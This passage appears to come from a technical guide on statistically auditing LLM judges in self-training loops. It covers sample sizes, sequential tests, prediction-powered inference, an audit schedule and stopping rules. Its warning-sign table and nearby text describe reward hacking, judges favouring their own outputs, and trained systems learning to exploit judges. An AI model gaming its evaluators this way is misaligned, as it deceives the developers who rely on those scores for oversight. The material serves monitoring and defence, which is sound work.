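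Training on audit items makes the system look better than it is. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time and the developer trains it to match the human ratings on half of the audit items, its measured agreement rises to 90%, even if it does no better on new outputs. Repeatedly using the same sample to choose the best of several versions, or to set confidence thresholds, also inflates measured agreement, but less. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that evaluation tools rarely separate the data used to adjust a judge from the data used to validate it.

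Ratings used to check a judge can later be used to train it, as long as they aren't then reused for checking. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a commercial system in which people rate about 300 outputs a week. The company checks the judge against these ratings and also adds them to its training and validation data. Each week's check uses new items, so the judge hasn't already been trained on them. However, the sample includes extra items from new parts of the catalogue, so the raw agreement rate doesn't show how often the judge and raters would agree across the system's whole output.

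A developer can correct for such oversampling by weighting each group by its real share of the output. This requires knowing how likely each item was to be sampled, which is impossible if someone picked the items by hand. Oversampling difficult items may not save much work anyway. *Who Drifted* (Yitao Li, 2026) cites a proof that, for estimating an average with this kind of method, concentrating on uncertain items is eventually no better than sampling at a fixed rate.

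### How many ratings it takes to notice a fall

Suppose the model judge has agreed with raters on 80% of items, and the developer wants to know if this falls to 75%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, derives the usual formula:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old agreement rate and p₁ the lower one. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The result is about 420 ratings, and the developer should raise the alarm if agreement in the sample is below about 76.8%. Smaller falls take far more ratings to detect:

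| Fall in agreement | Ratings needed | Time at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | 110 | 2 weeks |
| 80% to 75% | 420 | 8 weeks |
| 80% to 78% | 2,530 | About a year |

These figures assume that the developer knows the old rate exactly. If the developer also estimates the old rate from a sample, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 860 ratings in each period.

Eight weeks may be too long to wait. If the system trains every week, it will complete eight more rounds before the developer notices the fall. In the earlier example, five rounds raised the share of warm answers from 50% to 92%. A developer with few ratings should therefore train less often, or collect a full audit sample before each round.

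The overall agreement rate can also hide a serious failure in one topic. If a topic makes up 5% of outputs and agreement on it falls from 80% to 40%, overall agreement falls by only 2 points, a drop that would take about a year to detect. A few dozen random ratings from that topic would be enough to detect the failure. Yitao Li found the same problem in simulations where a strong model judge replaced the raters. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in one of them, while a monitor that tested each topic separately sometimes did, using the same number of judgments from the strong model.

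### Checking every week without constant false alarms

The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single test, so a developer who runs a new test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeated checks against a fixed threshold cause the same problem when samples are small. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) suggests a formal review if people override more than 15% of a judge's verdicts. If the true override rate is a steady 10% and the developer checks 50 verdicts a week, there is a 65% chance that the weekly rate will exceed 15% at least once in eight weeks.

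Yitao Li tested a common practice in which a team repeats a 5% test on recent data whenever a new result arrives. It raised a false alarm in 75% of simulations where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. In a simple version, the developer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.25 whenever the judge and a rater disagree, and multiplies it by 0.9375 whenever they agree. If agreement is still 80%, the score stays level on average:

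0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 1

The chance that such a score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the developer checks it. If agreement is 75% from the start, the score reaches 20 after a little over 400 ratings on average, about as many as the single test needs. The score tends to shrink while agreement holds at 80%, so a drop in agreement takes longer to detect if it follows a long stretch at 80%. Restarting the score at each training round avoids this, but allows another 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

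### Prediction-powered inference

The system also has thousands of model judgments, which cost little but are biased. If a judge approves 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, its approval rate will rise only from 55% to 83% when the share of good outputs rises from 50% to 90%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to combine many such judgments with a few human labels.

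Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the new version's answers to the previous version's. The estimate of this win rate is:

people's rate on the audit sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the audit sample)

In the plain form, λ is 1. Suppose people prefer the new version in 58% of 400 audited comparisons, while the judge prefers it in 57% of the same comparisons and in 60% of 100,000 others. The audit sample therefore seems slightly unfavorable to the new version, and the estimate is 58 + (60 − 57) = 61%. If a bias raised both of the judge's rates by 10 points, to 67% and 70%, the estimate would still be 61%.

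The method helps because it removes some of the random error that comes from which items people happened to rate. Suppose the true win rate is 60%, the model judge gives the same win rate and agrees with people on 80% of items, and model judgments are unlimited. With human ratings alone, the variance per rating is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In the plain form of the method, the remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between the human and model verdicts. Since the win rates are equal, this difference is +1 on 10% of items, −1 on another 10% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.20, which is 17% lower than with human ratings alone.

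The plain form relies on this judge too heavily. The best λ is the covariance between the two verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts. People and the judge both choose the new version on 50% of items, whereas unrelated verdicts would coincide in this way on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. The covariance is therefore 0.14, and the best λ is 0.14 / 0.24 = 0.58. Because the two variances are equal, 0.58 is also the correlation between the verdicts, and the variance falls by its square, 34%:

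| Method, with 400 human ratings | Variance per rating | 95% margin of error | Human ratings needed for the same precision without the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.24 | ±4.8 points | 400 |
| Plain form | 0.20 | ±4.4 points | 480 |
| Best weight | 0.16 | ±3.9 points | About 600 |

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) showed how to estimate the best weight from the data. If the judge is useless, the weight is close to zero and the method falls back on the human ratings, so with enough data it is essentially never worse than ignoring the judge.

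The method assumes that the audited items come from the same distribution as the rest, which is another reason to draw them at random. It also treats the human ratings as correct, so if raters overlook rare faults, the corrected estimate will miss them too. And it doesn't directly reduce the 420 ratings needed to detect a fall in agreement, because the judge's verdict on an answer doesn't predict whether people will agree with it. A second judge could help, since people are more likely to disagree with the first judge when the second one does.

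### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on these savings in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many model judgments the developer collects.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of the 100 answers. Even if the judge catches all ten wrong answers, it also rejects ten right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so using the judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most 44%. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, with the same pattern of errors, the limit would be just under 50%.

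The limit applies when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could save up to 75% of the labels. In tests with yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found possible savings of more than half only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Better judges don't remove the limit if the models they evaluate also improve. The limit is particularly relevant to self-curating systems, where the judge and the evaluated model are often the same.

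A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that one judge's verdicts will save many of the other's labels. In the earlier example of two judges who each approved 90 of 100 answers and agreed on 80, the squared correlation is only 0.01, so the saving would be about 1%. If each had approved half of the answers, the same 80% agreement would save 36%. Arawjo recommends using a model judge only if the squared correlation is at least 0.4, considers it unusable below 0.2, and requires at least 15 human labels. By this standard, the judge in the win-rate example, at 0.34, is only marginally worth using.

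### Comparing one version with the next

When people score two systems' outputs on the same inputs, the judge's usefulness depends on how well it predicts the difference between the two human scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, showed that the share of labels saved is about the squared correlation between the human and model score differences. They also developed a test for small samples, where the usual formulas can be unreliable.

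Model judgments can save very few human ratings when the audit compares successive versions of one system. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 35 coding agents on 250 software problems, using the projects' own tests as the reference. Adding model judgments to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5%, about as much as adding 10% more labels would. Successive versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so there are few real differences for the judge to detect.

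Correcting a judge's approval rate with old error rates can be worse than not correcting it. Say 60% of the old version's outputs are good, and the judge approves 90% of its good outputs and 40% of its bad ones. The old version's approval rate is then 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70%. The new version also produces 60% good outputs, but its bad ones are more convincing, so the judge approves 50% of them and the approval rate rises to 74%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (74 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 68% good outputs. The correction doubles the false gain from 4 points to 8.

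In Jiapeng Li's data, carrying over the previous version's correction raised the average error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends using a few fresh labels to test whether the old correction still holds for each new version. If it doesn't, the developer should recalibrate the judge or not report the result. Statistical adjustment without any trusted labels is no substitute because, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out, the developer then can't estimate the size of the bias from the data and has to assume it.

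### An audit schedule

A fall in agreement can mean that the outputs, the model judge or the raters have changed. The schedule below helps separate these causes. Its numbers are starting points, and the studies here tested individual checks, not the whole schedule.

| Items | Who scores them | When | What the check can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random new outputs | Raters and the current model judge | Every week | A growing gap between the judge and people |
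| 10 old items with earlier human ratings | Raters | Every week | A change in the raters |
| 200 old items with human ratings | The current model judge | After every training round | A change in the judge |
| Several thousand random new outputs | The current judge, a judge from another family and a frozen earlier judge | After every training round | A rise in score that only the current judge sees |

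School testing programs have long used old answers to check raters. In the national assessment run by NCES, the US agency for education statistics, current scorers re-mark some answers from earlier years. Their agreement with the old scores should be within 8 points of the agreement between scorers in the earlier year, or 10 points for items with longer scales. A larger gap leads to an investigation. A developer who gave raters ten old items a week would have 80 after eight weeks, enough for an 80% chance of noticing if agreement with the earlier ratings fell from 90% to 80%. The old items should look like the new ones, so that raters don't treat them differently.

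Re-scoring old items can expose a change in the judge because the system's latest outputs cannot affect those items. In Yitao Li's simulations, a newer Gemini model silently replaced the original judge and gave slightly higher scores. With 200 old items, and one re-scored for every five new outputs, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 old items, and one re-scored for every 20 new outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs for each type of output. In another test with the smaller set, the judge became harsher, and the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs.

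The developer should keep the old items unchanged. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises creating a new version of such a set when it needs revision and deciding in advance how much drift is acceptable. In a self-rewarding system, the judge changes with every round, so a shift in its scores isn't necessarily a fault, and it is an improvement if the new scores are closer to the human ratings.

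A judge from another model family is less likely to share the system's preference for its own outputs. A frozen earlier judge helps separate a change in outputs from a change in standards. If it scores the new outputs the same as the old ones while the current judge scores the new ones higher, the current judge has probably become more lenient. The system shouldn't train against either the frozen judge or the one from another family, or it may learn to exploit them too.

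Neither can replace people, because even an unchanged judge can make different mistakes about new outputs. Jiapeng Li found that the judge's mistakes differed detectably between coding agents in 32 of 60 comparisons. In eight of the 60, the judge's scores showed an improvement that the software tests could not confirm. Judges also accepted more of the failed code from stronger agents than from weaker ones, perhaps because it looked more convincing.

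### Warning signs and when to stop

Each combination of results suggests a different response:

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Raters contradict earlier ratings of old items | Fatigue or changed criteria | Check the raters and instructions, and regrade recent items before changing the model |
| The judge's scores of old items move away from the human ratings | A changed judge | Restore the earlier judge or recalibrate the new one |
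| Agreement falls on new outputs but not on old items | New kinds of output that the judge misjudges | Read the contested items and collect targeted ratings |
| The current judge's scores rise, but the outside judges' scores don't | Self-preference or reward hacking | Pause further rounds and collect a full audit sample |
| Outputs become longer or more alike | A small preference that grows with each round | Have people compare answers that differ mainly in that feature |
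| Human approval rises, but accuracy on checkable items doesn't | Answers that are better at pleasing raters | Give some raters more time and access to sources |
| The judge's scores rise, but people prefer the previous version | Reward hacking | Stop training |

Easily measured signs of a problem, such as rising length or a gap between model judges, will usually appear before the human ratings can confirm it, because with only 50 comparisons the margin of error on a win rate is about 14 points either way. When these signs appear, the developer should collect more human ratings straight away and pause training until the results are in.

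The developer should set a numerical threshold for stopping before training begins. One reasonable rule is to stop when people prefer the last approved version to the new one by more than chance can explain. With 400 random comparisons and a one-sided 5% test, the developer would stop if the new version's win rate fell below about 46%. With a judge as informative as the one in the win-rate example, the threshold for the corrected estimate would be nearly 47%. The developer should also stop if the checks on old items show that neither the raters nor the judge can be trusted, because the developer then can't tell whether further training is helping.

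After stopping the loop, the developer should return to the last version that passed an audit. If the faulty judge chose training data or memory entries, the developer should also remove everything it selected since that audit or have it rescored. Targeted ratings can then help repair the judge, but only a new random sample can show whether the repair worked.
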